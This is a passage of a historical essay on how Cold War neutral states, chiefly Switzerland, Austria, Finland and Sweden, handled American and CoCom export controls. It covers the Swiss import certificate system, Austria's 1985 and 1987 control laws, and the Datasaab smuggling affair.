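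The agreement had only a small effect on Swiss foreign trade as a whole. In the first year Swiss exporters used half of their List I allowance and less than a sixth of their List II allowance. Eastern Europe's share of Swiss trade had already fallen from 8.5 percent in 1947 to 5.7 percent in 1950, and it reached 3.5 percent in 1953. Ammann attributes this to the planned economies, which had little demand for Swiss consumer goods, and to the better terms that Swiss manufacturers found elsewhere. But Jensen-Eriksen notes that machine exports suffered and lists fear of American countermeasures among the reasons Swiss traders turned away from the East. Some firms may have left their quotas unused out of this fear, so the unused quotas do not show that the pressure was harmless.

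The Swiss had practical reasons to keep some of this trade. Homberger thought Switzerland might one day be glad to have the Eastern markets again. Compensation for nationalised Swiss property also depended on this trade. Poland, for example, had agreed in 1949 to pay 53.5 million francs through deductions from what Switzerland paid for Polish goods, mainly coal. Poland was supposed to finish paying in 13 years, but Swiss coal imports fell and the payments continued until the mid-1970s.

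In September 1954, after CoCom had shortened its lists, the Swiss government ended the Hotz-Linder agreement. Switzerland continued to restrict strategic exports on its own authority, and the Soviet Union considered these restrictions too strict.

### Austria before and after neutrality

In occupied Austria, American officials took part in export control. In the autumn of 1948 they worked out a control programme with Chancellor Leopold Figl and Foreign Minister Karl Gruber. An American screening committee in Vienna then examined applications to export American goods to Austria. Using American files, Rathkolb (2006) found in *Austria* that the committee examined more than 4,500 applications between 1948 and 1951 and reported 380 of them, about one in twelve, to Washington for refusal.

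The Americans also supervised what Austria sold. In 1952 Austrian officials asked for American permission to exchange 1,354 tons of steel for 60,000 tons of briquettes from the Soviet zone of Germany, and had to reduce the deal. Exports by Soviet-run factories in the Soviet zone of Austria were more delicate, because the Soviets could retaliate by blocking transport. Austrian officials nevertheless showed all these factories' applications to the American embassy, and the trade ministry turned many of them down for lack of foreign exchange.

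After the occupation ended, some Austrians tried to take a more neutral line on trade. American diplomats warned them that breaking the embargo would stop the remaining Marshall Plan payments and deliveries of surplus goods, and endanger imports from the United States. On 15 February 1956 Figl, by then foreign minister, advised the cabinet to comply. In his report he cited "the instinct for economic self-preservation", since a country that ignored the embargo risked becoming one of its targets. Austria accordingly stopped exporting goods including brass pipes and sheet brass to the East, and its ambassador in Washington received each new American list.

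Austria could ask for exceptions, but usually had less success than CoCom's members. In May 1958 Chancellor Julius Raab asked the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, to let Austria sell a rolling mill to Czechoslovakia. The order was worth 1.9 million dollars, about half of which would go to a struggling factory that the Soviets had run until 1955. When Dulles refused, Raab publicly criticised this "intransigent attitude" and tried to arrange the sale through a Canadian group and the Soviet Union. Rathkolb could not establish whether the deal went through.

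### Finland keeps selling its own goods

Finland gave the United States less than the other neutrals did, although its position would suggest that it had the least freedom of them all. It shared a long border with the Soviet Union and had to send it large war reparations until 1952. In the early Cold War, the communist countries bought a fifth to a quarter of Finnish exports, at prices very profitable for Finnish companies.

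Finland made no official or unofficial agreement with the Americans, but it quietly prevented Western strategic goods from passing through to the Soviet Union. Jensen-Eriksen describes its methods in *The Northern Front in the Technological Cold War* (2019). The Finnish and Soviet governments negotiated trade quotas, every exporter needed a permit, and the Bank of Finland handled the payments. Officials could stop a re-export by citing the quotas or the rules on Finnish content, without mentioning CoCom. They also had a financial reason to do so, because Finland paid for Western components in hard currency but received only inconvertible roubles for the finished product.

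Finland continued to sell Finnish tankers, copper and cable to the Soviet Union despite American objections. After CoCom removed many of these items from its lists in 1954 and 1958, the sales no longer did much harm to the embargo.

The Western powers tolerated this because they feared that strict controls might damage the Finnish economy, strengthen the Finnish communists and push the country towards the Soviet bloc. Britain also wanted to protect its trade with Finland, and Norway and Denmark opposed restrictions. Sweden and Switzerland could not make the same argument, since nobody seriously expected them to join the Soviet side. Finland's position was closer to that of the neutrals in the world wars, who could bargain because both camps had something to lose.

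### Denmark and the price of staying outside

Sweden and Switzerland had refused to join CoCom in order to keep an independent trade policy, but Denmark, which joined, often had a more independent policy than they did. The historian Birgit Karlsson, whose work Jensen-Eriksen draws on, concluded that Denmark traded relatively independently despite its formal membership, while Sweden made extensive concessions even though it was formally independent.

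Small CoCom members could join forces in Paris to block an American proposal, and in 1951 the Danes even resisted attempts to put pressure on Sweden and Switzerland. A neutral state faced the Americans alone and had to keep proving that it could be trusted. Danish and Norwegian officials passed information about CoCom's discussions to the Swedes. Swiss and Swedish officials also met in Stockholm to exchange information about East-West trade, as a record published by Dodis shows, but the neutrals never negotiated as a group. Sweden even sent reports to CoCom on its own strategic exports to Finland.

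The comparison is a stronger criticism of Sweden than of Switzerland. Swiss officials gave the Americans no more information than they had to. Swiss quotas were also looser than CoCom's rules, so CoCom membership would not obviously have given Swiss firms more freedom to trade.

### Compliance and trade with the East

During the Korean War the European neutrals supplied roughly half of non-communist countries' exports to communist Europe, and at the end of the 1950s they still supplied close to 40 percent. Some historians therefore call them "path-breakers" in building contacts between East and West. Jensen-Eriksen acknowledges that neutral countries protected their Eastern trade better than CoCom's members did, partly because their restrictions were milder and partly because communist governments found small neutrals less threatening. But *No room for neutrality?* concludes that the neutrals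 failed the test of the embargo, because all of them ended up helping one side.

The two judgements can be reconciled because the shares cover all goods, and a country could sell plenty of unlisted products to the East while refusing to sell listed ones. The total trade had also shrunk, in part because CoCom's members had withdrawn from it. The shares also combine countries with very different interests. Finland and Austria had strong reasons to trade with the East, Switzerland had rather few, and Ireland hardly traded there at all. The shares show that neutrality was good for business with the communist countries, but not that a neutral could refuse the United States over the goods on its lists. Only Finland held out for long on those goods.

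The neutrals may have complied out of fear or because they agreed with the policy, but many had no wish to strengthen the Soviet Union. A British official suspected in 1950 that the Swiss were "genuinely anxious not to help the Russians". SKF assured the Americans that it was on the Western side, and Finnish industrialists, most of them strongly anti-communist, used their cooperation to show that they sided with the West.

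Sweden and Switzerland had been anti-communist well before 1950, but they made their main concessions only after the United States had held up their supplies, so conviction does not explain the timing. In Austria, Figl based his advice to the cabinet on self-preservation, and Raab looked for a way around the embargo as soon as a large order was at stake. Shared anti-communist views probably made the controls easier to run once they existed, and may help explain why the Swiss kept theirs after 1954.

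Sweden also had something to gain. In 1952 the US National Security Council accepted Swedish non-alignment and favoured selling Sweden strategic technology on the same terms as NATO countries. That summer Sweden obtained the right to buy American military equipment in return for promising not to re-export it without permission. Stenlås and Nilsson point out that Sweden built its own advanced weapons to show that it depended on neither bloc, but could not build them without Western technology.

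The Swedish government ended its commitment to CoCom in December 1967. An election was due the following year, and ministers knew that a forthcoming dissertation by the economist Gunnar Adler-Karlsson would reveal the arrangement. The Poles had already inferred it from Sweden's ball bearing trade in the early 1950s, so by 1967 the government was probably keeping it secret mainly from Swedish voters.

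## The Swiss import certificate: enforcing another country's controls

Switzerland ended the Hotz-Linder agreement in 1954 but kept the import certificates it had introduced in January 1951. By the 1980s it had built a control system around them. Swiss officials ran this system under Swiss law, but much of their work was carrying out decisions that Washington or CoCom had already made.

The fullest account of how the import certificate worked is the CIA's *Switzerland* (1987), a secret evaluation of Swiss law by the agency's own lawyers that draws partly on talks with American and Swiss officials. The lawyers were looking for ways Western technology could reach the Soviet bloc, so they list Swiss sales of advanced goods to the East as a weakness. A Swiss trade official would have called these sales normal business.

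### One machine, from application to re-export

In the 1980s, an American supplier needed an export licence to sell a Swiss firm a computer on CoCom's list. Before issuing the licence, the US Commerce Department wanted to see a Swiss import certificate, known as the "Swiss Blue".

Only a firm with an established business in Switzerland and an entry in the trade register could apply. It filled in a four-sheet form, describing the computer in enough detail for an inspector to identify it later and giving its value, country of origin and, if known, final user. By signing, the firm accepted the duties that came with the certificate.

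The form went to the government's import and export division, where each official handled all the firms in one part of the alphabet and so came to know most of them. If a firm was new, the official looked it up in the telephone directory and the trade register and asked for a signed statement of how it would use the computer. The official asked more questions if the firm gave a post-office box as its address or named a freight forwarder as the final user. Well-known firms could get a general certificate that let them import freely up to a set value. The division refused a certificate if the firm already had a foreign buyer for the computer, because the certificate was supposed to guarantee that the computer would stay in Switzerland.

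The firm usually had its certificate within two or three days. It sent the certificate to the American supplier, who submitted it with the export licence application. When the computer reached Switzerland, the firm had to prove its arrival, for example by sending the division the customs receipt and the supplier's invoice. If six months passed without proof, the division wrote to ask for it. Each month it sent foreign governments a list of expired certificates for which it had no record of arrival. Without these checks, a dealer could have used a Swiss certificate to obtain the American licence and then shipped the computer directly to Moscow.

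The duties still applied after the computer arrived. If the firm sold the computer to another Swiss company, it had to pass the duties on in writing before handing the machine over. To sell it abroad, the firm needed permission from the division, which under a 1983 ordinance gave it only if the country that had asked for the certificate agreed.

Swiss officials forwarded these requests without judging them. The Americans answered, but other CoCom governments often ignored the requests, and some replied that re-export controls were an unjustified claim to jurisdiction abroad. Swiss officials told the Americans that they refused permission in such cases. A Swiss firm could therefore lose a sale because a Western European government did not care where the goods went.

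### The list and the ceiling for Swiss-made goods

A machine made entirely in Switzerland was not covered by any promise to a foreign government, but its maker still needed a Swiss export licence if the machine was on the "Red Export List". The Swiss government had derived this list from CoCom's and updated it whenever CoCom changed its own.

Franz Blankart, the ambassador responsible for Swiss trade agreements, explained in a Swiss newspaper interview in August 1984 why Swiss goods also needed export licences (translated by the American government in JPRS's *West Europe Report*, 1984). If Swiss goods had been exempt, he said, an exporter could have passed off a foreign machine as Swiss. The licences also let the government hold Swiss exports to embargoed countries at the *courant normal*, the normal level of trade.

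By 1987 the *courant normal* had become an annual ceiling of 55 to 60 million francs, or about 37 to 40 million dollars, on sales of listed Swiss goods to the Soviet bloc. It equalled 2.7 percent of all Swiss exports to the bloc in 1986. Officials raised it from time to time, taking account of inflation, the growth of Swiss exports and changes to CoCom's list. They treated it as a target, and when a year's sales reached it, further exporters went on a waiting list.

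The CIA traced the ceiling to the "gentlemen's agreement" of 1951 and wrote that the United States had acquiesced in the trade for 35 years. In practice, the bargain outlasted the agreement by three decades. The ceiling had also become more of a burden. Swiss exporters had not used up their first allowances, but by the 1980s Swiss officials believed their industry could sell considerably more than the ceiling allowed.

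The CIA complained mainly that the Swiss measured this trade by its value in francs, so the most advanced equipment on the list used up no more of the ceiling than the least advanced equipment of the same value. American officials offered to warn the Swiss in advance about particularly sensitive shipments. The Swiss refused because they considered such consultations equivalent to joining CoCom.

The Swiss said they stopped some especially sensitive exports on their own initiative, but that confidentiality laws prevented them from giving details. The Americans doubted that Swiss officials could always recognise such exports, since few of them knew much about advanced technology. The officials got technical advice from the Swiss manufacturers' association, a private body with an obvious interest in exports.

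### When an American part became Swiss

Many products fell between these two tracks because Swiss manufacturers had built foreign parts into them. The import and export division counted such a product as Swiss if it met two conditions. The controlled foreign parts could make up no more than about 10 to 15 percent of its final value, and they had to be so well integrated that nobody could remove them easily or without seriously damaging the product.

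Consider a hypothetical Swiss measuring machine that sells for 500,000 francs and contains 40,000 francs' worth of American processor boards on CoCom's list. The boards make up 8 percent of the machine's value. If they are also hard to remove, the machine counts as Swiss, and its maker can sell it to the Soviet Union under the annual ceiling with only a Swiss licence, even though the boards entered Switzerland under an import certificate. If the maker puts the same boards into a smaller machine that sells for 200,000 francs, their share rises to 20 percent and the maker must ask Washington. At a price of 300,000 francs the share is about 13 percent, and whether the maker must ask depends on which end of the range officials apply.

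The Swiss argued that a part built into a Swiss product had been "consumed" in Switzerland. By that reasoning, the importer had kept its promise to use the boards in Switzerland or to ask before re-exporting them. The Entente's limit in the First World War had been much stricter, at 2 percent.

The example shows the rule's weakness, since the boards are equally useful to a Soviet engineer in all three machines. The integration test should have stopped a buyer from ordering the machine just to take out the boards, but the CIA thought this could still happen. Austrian officials had similar trouble when they tried to distinguish parts that worked only inside the finished product from parts that someone could use separately. Stankövsky's *Österreich und das COCOM*, a 1990 article for an Austrian economic research institute, reports that the distinction proved unworkable.

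A product that counted as Swiss under Swiss rules could still be subject to American re-export control because of its American parts. According to Stankövsky, this applied if the product itself was on the American list. The maker of the 500,000-franc machine could therefore have Swiss approval for the sale and still be breaking American law.

### Goods in transit

Until the end of 1985, Swiss law did not control goods that only passed through the country. A dealer could bring a computer into a Swiss bonded warehouse, where the law did not treat it as having entered the Swiss market, and send it on to the Soviet bloc.

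Swiss rules in force from 1 January 1986 prohibited transit unless the dealer could prove that the country of origin allowed the shipment to its final destination. Dealers had ten days to produce the proof before customs seized the goods. Taking goods out of a bonded warehouse counted as transit, and nobody could upgrade equipment stored there. The ordinance did not mention CoCom, and on paper it enforced any country's export rules, including the Soviet Union's.

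Customs officers made one large exception for shipments to members of the European Community and the European Free Trade Association, which they assumed were lawful. They did not ask for documents for these shipments because checking every one would have overwhelmed them. The exempted countries included Austria and Finland, whose own re-export controls were much looser. A dealer could send a computer through Zurich to Vienna without showing any papers, then try to move it east.

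The CIA knew of only one case in which the Swiss had used the new rules. They had impounded an American VAX computer in the Zurich transit zone, on its way from Italy to the Soviet bloc, after a customs officer noticed incomplete or incorrect labels on the crates. The agency's lawyers inferred that the discovery was pure luck, since the Swiss would surely have publicized a find made by a routine check. This inference is weak, because the same evaluation describes the Swiss as avoiding all publicity about their export controls, even when it would have pleased the Americans.

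### Gaps in the certificate system

CoCom's own members created the largest gap. A certificate bound a Swiss importer only if the supplier's government had asked for one, and many governments did not. The United States asked most consistently. West Germany usually asked when it licensed a single shipment, but not when it issued the bulk licences that covered much of its high-technology trade. France was lax, and Italy reportedly used its indifference to re-export controls to win business. Austria, Ireland and Sweden asked regularly, although none of them belonged to CoCom.

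Without a certificate, a firm that wanted to re-export listed goods needed only a Swiss licence, which officials granted routinely. The Swiss complained about this for years but refused to impose controls that the supplier had not requested, again because they thought doing so would amount to joining CoCom. But they got around the German bulk licences by persuading the Swiss subsidiary of a German company to cover its imports with general certificates.

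Swiss law also did not cover the "mailbox companies", firms registered in Switzerland that bought Western technology and sold it to the Soviet bloc without the goods entering Switzerland. The Swiss rarely claimed jurisdiction over business done abroad, and they objected when the Americans did. The CIA thought effective control of these firms was unlikely.

Prosecutions were rare. The law allowed fines of up to 100,000 francs, and up to a year in prison for serious deliberate offences. In the one certificate case the American embassy in Bern reported, a firm had re-exported goods without permission and paid 5,000 francs. Customs could impose heavier penalties, up to six times the value of the goods, but did not publish them, so the public record probably understates enforcement.

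The agency's lawyers found no ready evidence against the Swiss belief that their system worked as well as that of any CoCom country except the United States, but they thought the "minuscule record" of enforcement raised serious questions. They advised Washington not to press for stricter laws, but to ask the Swiss through the existing quiet channels to show that the current laws worked.

### Why American inspectors could not visit Swiss firms

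American officials liked to check a foreign buyer before granting a licence and to check afterwards that the goods were where they should be, but they could have gone to prison for doing this in Switzerland.

Article 271 of the Swiss Criminal Code forbids anyone to perform official acts for a foreign state on Swiss territory without permission. Article 273 makes it a crime to seek out a Swiss business secret for a foreign government or company, or to reveal one to either. An importer that voluntarily showed its files to an American inspector could therefore be guilty as well.

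One of these laws, Article 271, originated in 1935, when parliament acted after Nazi agents kidnapped the exiled German journalist Berthold Jacob from Basel. Until then, as *Article 271(1) of the Swiss Criminal Code* (2024) recounts, Swiss law did not stop foreign police informers and spies from working in the country. The CIA suspected that the laws existed to protect Switzerland's profitable role as a haven for international business. That does not explain Article 271's origin, but it may explain why the Swiss held on to the laws so firmly.

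The Swiss government could grant exceptions, and had once let American officials help inspect food and drug laboratories, but it always refused in matters of technology transfer. It also turned down an American request to station a customs attaché in Bern, because each of the attaché's investigations would have needed its own exception and other countries might have asked for the same privilege. Swiss officials added that a formal post would spoil cooperation that depended on discretion.

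The Swiss did make the checks themselves when the Americans asked. No other CoCom country asked, and the Swiss thought the checks unnecessary once they had vouched for an importer with a certificate. American embassy officials generally agreed that the Swiss checks made up for some of what the embassy could not do itself. Austria let American officials make their own checks as long as they notified its government.

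The Americans also obtained information through private companies. Their officials could not enter a Swiss warehouse, but some bulk licences required American suppliers to audit their foreign customers, and these audits collected much of what the officials wanted to know. The Swiss attorney general ruled that a Swiss firm could tell its American supplier who its own customers were, what it had sold them, and either the price or the quantity. The supplier could review documents about the firm's duties under the licence, but not its other files. Many Swiss firms then added a clause to their sales contracts warning buyers that the American supplier would receive these details.

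A treaty on legal assistance, in force since 1977, also covered criminal cases. It normally required the conduct to be an offence in both countries, and breaking the terms of a certificate met that requirement. But requests took too long to stop a shipment already on its way.

### Article 271 today

Article 271 is still in force. It carries up to three years in prison or a monetary penalty, and at least one year in prison in serious cases, according to the current text of the *Swiss Criminal Code* (1937) on droit-bilingue.ch. The courts still apply it, even to people who hand over their own company's records. On 1 November 2021, the Federal Supreme Court upheld the conviction and 10,000-franc fine of a company chairman who had given the US Department of Justice the files of 109 customers, according to Mondaq's *New precedent does not provide clear guidance*.

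Switzerland relaxed its rules for foreign civil lawsuits on 1 January 2026. Foreign courts and parties may now question a witness in Switzerland by video if they notify the Swiss justice ministry 14 days ahead, according to Mondaq's *New rules to facilitate cross-border civil proceedings effective 1 January 2026*. The new rules also confirm that companies may voluntarily produce documents for such lawsuits. The rules do not cover export-control inspections, so a foreign inspector still needs Swiss authorisation to examine a Swiss factory.

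Swiss law today also reflects the old re-export rule. The ordinance on goods control, in the text on droit-bilingue.ch, lets officials refuse an export licence if the country of origin has told Switzerland that its consent is required and has not given it.

### How much autonomy the system preserved

In an interview, Ambassador Blankart called it "completely inappropriate" to say that Switzerland had joined the CoCom embargo. He described the Swiss system as autonomous and said one of its aims was to spare Swiss companies from submitting directly to American law.

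It achieved part of this aim. The certificate system put into practice the Swiss government's 1939 decision to run any future trade controls itself. Swiss firms dealt with Swiss officials, could appeal to Swiss courts and did not face American inspections. These were advantages for companies with trade secrets to protect.

Switzerland had much less say over where goods could go. When a machine came from abroad, the supplier's government decided where it could be sent, and the Swiss enforced that decision. The Swiss government controlled exports of Swiss machines using a list written by an organisation in which it had no vote, but it kept the right to sell a limited amount to the East and to choose which sales to allow. The Swiss defended this right stubbornly, although the sums were small, because it was the clearest difference between their policy and an embargo.

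Blankart also denied that anyone had put pressure on Switzerland to join CoCom. That may be literally true, but the Americans had held up Swiss imports in 1951 and had little need to repeat the threat by 1984. Blankart said that the CoCom list included goods "without which a modern industry like our own cannot function", and that Swiss firms could not buy them without guaranteeing where they would end up.

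Swiss insistence on autonomy had practical effects, some of which the Americans disliked. If a supplier neglected to ask for a certificate, its goods could leave Switzerland freely, and American experts had no say over individual Swiss sales. The United States tolerated this partly because it trusted the Swiss to do most of what it wanted. It had less confidence in Austria. Austrian certificates had no basis in law until 1985, and in 1987 the CIA still described the country as a popular route for diverting technology to the East.

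## American licence pressure in the 1980s: Austria's chip factory and Sweden's Datasaab

The United States lost interest in the neutrals' Eastern trade during the détente of the 1970s. According to Rathkolb, senior officials in the Johnson administration had already concluded in 1966 that the CoCom embargo had hardly affected the Soviet economy or its military strength. American interest returned after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979 and the Polish government declared martial law two years later.

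The United States first tried to punish the Soviet Union by withholding grain, with little success. Andreas Khol, a conservative Austrian member of parliament, explained what followed in an October 1984 article translated by JPRS, the American government's translation service. The Americans looked for goods that other countries could not easily supply instead and settled on electronics. This choice hurt the neutral states badly because they sold most of their goods in the West and needed American chips and computers to compete there.

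### Slow licences and fast licences

A distribution licence, a type of bulk licence, allowed an American manufacturer to ship controlled goods to approved foreign customers without applying for a separate licence for each delivery.

In March 1984 the Americans stopped granting year-long general licences for the most important high-technology goods, according to an article in the Austrian magazine Profil that JPRS translated. Computers and semiconductors that used to reach Austria within a few weeks now took at least six months. According to Khol, the Americans also threatened to give Austria no more general licences, even for goods it needed itself, if it could not guarantee that American goods would stay out of the East.

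The Americans could put pressure on Austria just by delaying licences, without refusing any. An Austrian manufacturer that waited six months for a part could lose customers to a Swiss competitor that got it in three weeks. Stankövsky thinks that slower deliveries alone would have weakened Austrian firms against those of the other neutral countries, and that this strongly influenced Austrian policy.

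In July 1985, Congress added a reward for countries that cooperated on export controls. McKenzie explained the new rules to American exporters in *The Export Administration Amendments Act of 1985*. A firm's licence to ship controlled goods to a CoCom country would take effect automatically 15 working days after it applied, unless officials had already decided the case or asked for another 15 working days. Less sensitive goods would no longer need a licence. The act also required the president to negotiate with countries outside CoCom, and any country that agreed to comparable controls would get similar treatment. This became known as "5(k)" status, after a section of American export law.

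Seven weeks before the act, the US Commerce Department had made distribution licences harder to obtain. This gave the neutrals more reason to want the new privileges, and they could qualify for them without joining CoCom.

### The chip factory at Unterpremstätten

Austria's state steel company, VOEST, had been in growing difficulty since the late 1970s. Nationalised companies in Austria did not dismiss workers at that time, so VOEST looked for new products to replace the steel it could no longer sell. In the early 1980s it agreed with an American chip maker, American Microsystems, to build a factory at Unterpremstätten that would make chips to customers' specifications. American Microsystems took 51 percent of the joint venture and VOEST 49 percent.

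The Austrian factory needed American technology, and Washington attached strict conditions to the export licences. Although an American company, American Microsystems, held the majority stake, the conditions still applied because the technology had to be exported from the United States.

Rathkolb calls the project an important trigger for the dispute over Austrian export controls, and Stankövsky suggests that it may have first drawn American attention to Austria. VOEST also wanted an American licence for a plant to make storage disks, which Stankövsky considers another probable influence on Austrian policy. The Austrian government was trying to rescue VOEST, its largest steel company, with American technology, so it was in a poor position to argue with Washington about computers in transit.

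American officials were already inspecting equipment inside Austria. They regularly visited the computer centre of the engineering firm Elin to check that its VAX computers were still there. These fast American machines could help guide rockets, and the Soviet bloc wanted them badly. The Americans also checked equipment at VOEST. A company spokesman told Profil, "We had to agree to these controls when we purchased the equipment."

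### "I hate the Austrians"

The public accusations began in the autumn of 1982, when Fred Iklé and Richard Perle, two senior US Defense Department officials, held a press conference and presented Austria as a gateway through which strategic technology reached the Warsaw Pact. The press conference surprised Austrian diplomats, and Rathkolb believes that the State Department had no part in it. The Commerce Department then placed new restrictions on licences for Austria. In July 1984 the Wall Street Journal ran a series on the subject and quoted an American agent as saying "I dislike the Russians, but I hate the Austrians".

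The accusations contained a good deal of truth. Khol thought the Americans were making Austria a scapegoat, but he acknowledged that firms and smugglers were sending much high technology to the East through Austria, some of it small enough to fit in a briefcase. He pointed out, however, that many American companies had set up front firms in Austria to do this. He suspected that Washington singled out Austria because criticising a country outside NATO caused no trouble among the allies, some of which were doing what Austria was accused of.

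Rathkolb infers from American officials' noticeable restraint in the 1984 talks that the actual traffic was modest. But the officials also wanted to avoid seeming to dictate Austrian law, which would explain their restraint just as well.

Austrian officials had few means of stopping the traffic. A firm that broke the terms of an import certificate faced no penalty under Austrian law, and officials could only inform the supplier's government. A 1976 customs agreement with the United States often failed because the Austrian customs service, which was responsible for it, belonged to the finance ministry, while the trade ministry controlled goods crossing the border.

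### Whether neutrality stood in the way

The Soviet side urged Austria to resist the Americans because it was neutral. Khol replied that neutrality law did not cover peacetime trade, and that Austria should simply compare what it would lose in imports with what it would lose in exports. He noted that Sweden and Switzerland had made this comparison and chosen strict controls to protect their imports.

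Stankövsky considers the problem harder, because Austria would contradict its neutral status either by openly helping to enforce the embargo or by becoming a tool for evading it. Austria had joined sanctions against Rhodesia and South Africa, but in 1980 it declined to join the American embargo on Iran. The United States and the Soviet Union had both signed the Austrian State Treaty, and Austria tried to avoid conflict with either. Stankövsky concludes that no entirely correct solution existed and that the result could only be a compromise shaped by American pressure and Austria's economic interests.

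Khol was right about the law, but Stankövsky was more concerned with Austria's credibility. Moscow is not known to have objected after Austria introduced its new controls, so Austria had little reason to worry on this point.

Khol also thought that Austria had invited the pressure by having no export control law. The Americans could see that Austria could not enforce its own promises, so pressing for a law looked worthwhile.

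### The law of January 1985

For a long time Austrian politicians rejected the accusations and refused to change the law. They set up a working group of officials from several ministries, which first waited to see what Switzerland would do. Ferdinand Lacina, who led the talks with the United States, said in August 1984 that Austria needed to know what the Americans wanted, and that the Americans themselves did not yet know exactly.

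The working group drafted an amendment to the foreign trade law in the second half of 1984. Parliament passed it on 12 December, and it took effect on 9 January 1985, giving the import certificate a legal basis. As in Switzerland, a firm needed official permission to re-export goods covered by a certificate, and anyone who bought them in Austria had to accept the same obligation. The Austrian rule also applied after a firm had processed the goods or built them into something else, and buyers had to keep records that the trade ministry could inspect at any time. Offenders faced fines or up to two years in prison. The law also required a licence for exports of computers, wherever they had been made.

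Chancellor Fred Sinowatz had publicly rejected NATO demands for a ban on exporting Austrian-made technology. Apart from the rule on computers, the law therefore covered only goods imported under a certificate. It did not mention CoCom or the communist countries, so officials could in principle also have used it to stop a firm from selling Soviet goods to the West.

This caution made the law hard to apply. If an Austrian company imported an American circuit board under a certificate and built it into a machine tool, it needed permission to export the machine, but the law gave officials no test for deciding whether to grant it. They first considered using the customs rules of origin, under which a product could usually count as Austrian if about half its value came from work done in Austria. But the Americans did not accept that test for their own controls.

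That left the ministry with two choices. It could ban the export of everything that contained a controlled part, or it could look up the machine on CoCom's list. A ban would have been stricter than CoCom's own rules and, because the law named no destinations, would logically have covered sales to West Germany too. In practice, officials were soon using the list, which Austria had refused to adopt in 1984.

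The Americans still considered the system inadequate. Having to pass on the conditions with every sale created a lot of paperwork, and the law gave officials no power over goods in transit or in customs-free zones. A dealer could declare that a shipment was going from Germany to Italy through Austria, then send it east.

### The unsigned memorandum of 1987

President Ronald Reagan raised the transit of goods through Austria with the Austrian ambassador, Thomas Klestil, on 27 April 1987. He said that the huge volume of this traffic made Austria a target for illegal diversions, and that transit controls would show the country was serious about protecting American technology. According to the background notes for the meeting, which Rathkolb found in Reagan's presidential library, Austrian officials had "bent the rules" in 1985 to stop a diversion. In 1986 the same "extra-legal" method failed,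 and many items from a large consignment of computer equipment reached Eastern Europe. Reagan raised the matter again with Chancellor Franz Vranitzky on 21 May 1987.

In July, shortly before a CoCom meeting, the Austrians agreed to change the law and control goods in transit. A 12-page memorandum, which neither side signed, recorded the details, including a licence requirement for everything on CoCom's list. Leaving it unsigned probably served the same purpose as the oral agreement the Swiss had insisted on in 1951, since the Austrian government could present the new law as its own decision.

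American officials had investigated Austrian companies several times because they regarded the country as a convenient corridor (Kochinke, 1987, *Austrian-U.S. Cooperation in Export Control Enforcement Enhanced*). On 31 August 1987 the two governments exchanged notes on closer cooperation between their customs services. A later article, *Austrian Cooperation Produces Lifting of U.S. Trade Restrictions* (Kochinke, 1987), credits this cooperation with ending American restrictions on trade with Austria.

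The new law took effect at the start of 1988. Its List C matched CoCom's list, and exporters needed a licence for anything on it, whatever its origin or destination. The licence requirement now covered transit too. Customs officers could not judge whether a computer was fast enough to be on the list, so the exporter had to declare whether the computer needed a licence and was liable if the declaration was wrong.

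Austria soon relaxed the procedure for trade with Western Europe. By October 1989, customs offices were automatically approving all List C exports to the European Community and the European Free Trade Association, except supercomputers. They did the same for personal computers exported anywhere in the world.

Austria held to the principle, which its politicians often repeated, that Austrian products could go to the East without restriction. The ministry would therefore have to approve an application for a listed product that contained no controlled foreign parts. Unlike Switzerland, Austria set no ceiling on such sales. This seldom mattered, because Austria made so little high technology of its own. Rathkolb knows of only one case in which exports of Austrian-made technology became a problem for CoCom's experts. Stankövsky mentions press reports of an American complaint about Austrian forging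 machines, which the Soviet Union was said to be using to make mortars.

### Datasaab's order from Moscow

Sweden's case was more embarrassing. In September 1975 the electronics company Stansaab won a Soviet order worth about 320 million kronor for air traffic control systems in Moscow, Kyiv and Mineralnye Vody. The Soviet Union wanted the Moscow system ready for the 1980 Olympic Games. The Swedish state and the aircraft maker Saab-Scania each owned half of Stansaab, which became part of Datasaab in 1978.

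The system contained American components, so Stansaab needed American licences. By the spring of 1977 it had been waiting a long time for an answer, although the Swedish government had tried to speed things up. In November 1981 the Swedish business magazine Veckans Affärer published an article, translated by JPRS, that reconstructed what happened next from board minutes and dozens of interviews.

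The Americans were most worried about the extractors, devices that pick out aircraft from raw radar echoes. Air traffic controllers need them to guide planes that carry no identification equipment. In July 1977 Stansaab's chief executive, Gunnar Wedell, submitted a new licence application that left the extractors out. He told the board only on 15 September, when asked directly. Saab-Scania's representative then had his dissent recorded in the minutes.

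By that time the equipment was standing in Stansaab's storerooms, ready for delivery and running up interest. Wedell proposed shipping it unlicensed and calling it a "loan" to the Russians until the company could obtain a licence. One board member warned of serious diplomatic consequences and another wanted to consult the government. The board neither accepted the proposal nor firmly rejected it. Its members drafted a letter to the minister of industry saying that Stansaab might have to break the contract, deliver without a licence or replace the controlled parts, but they never signed or sent it.

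The Americans approved the reduced application in October 1977, and Stansaab began deliveries late that autumn. Veckans Affärer argued that the licence had been broken from that moment, because the system did not work without extractors and the Soviet Union would not have accepted it without them. Some board members said the system could have worked without them. Wedell visited Washington around the end of 1977 and reportedly came back with the message that the Americans were ready to license the missing equipment after all. If Stansaab expected a second licence, it could have waited for it, but it bought American components and relabelled them, and Soviet diplomats took them to Moscow.

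The Swedish government was also at fault. It had promised the Americans reports on the deliveries, but the ministry of industry did not send them. The state half-owned the exporter and guaranteed its good conduct to the United States, so it had an interest in not looking too closely.

The project itself was no secret. The Swedish Air Force's magazine, FV-nytt (1980), reported that the control centre at Mineralnye Vody had opened in 1979 and was built around Datasaab's Censor 932 computers. The smuggling came to light in autumn 1980. Early in 1981 the telephone company Ericsson bought Datasaab and inherited the American investigation. In April 1984 Ericsson agreed to pay a fine of 3.12 million dollars. OpenSanctions' *DATASAAB CONTRACTING AB* shows an entry for that company, dated 30 April 1984, on the American list of firms barred from receiving American exports.

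In *Datasaabaffären och amerikansk exportkontrollpolitik*, a student paper at Lund University, Persson and Ångquist (2024) conclude that the Reagan administration's wish for stricter export rules largely determined how people understood and handled the affair. This may explain why the case became so prominent, but it does not explain the breach, which the board was discussing more than three years before Reagan took office.

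### An order that Ericsson did not pursue

At the 1984 exchange rate, the fine was roughly 25 million kronor, less than a tenth of the value of the Soviet order. The threat to Ericsson's supplies was more serious. In the same year the company gave up a lucrative contract to equip Hungary's telephone network with digital exchanges, explaining that the American government would refuse export permits for the components. According to Profil, Ericsson decided it was wiser not to try.

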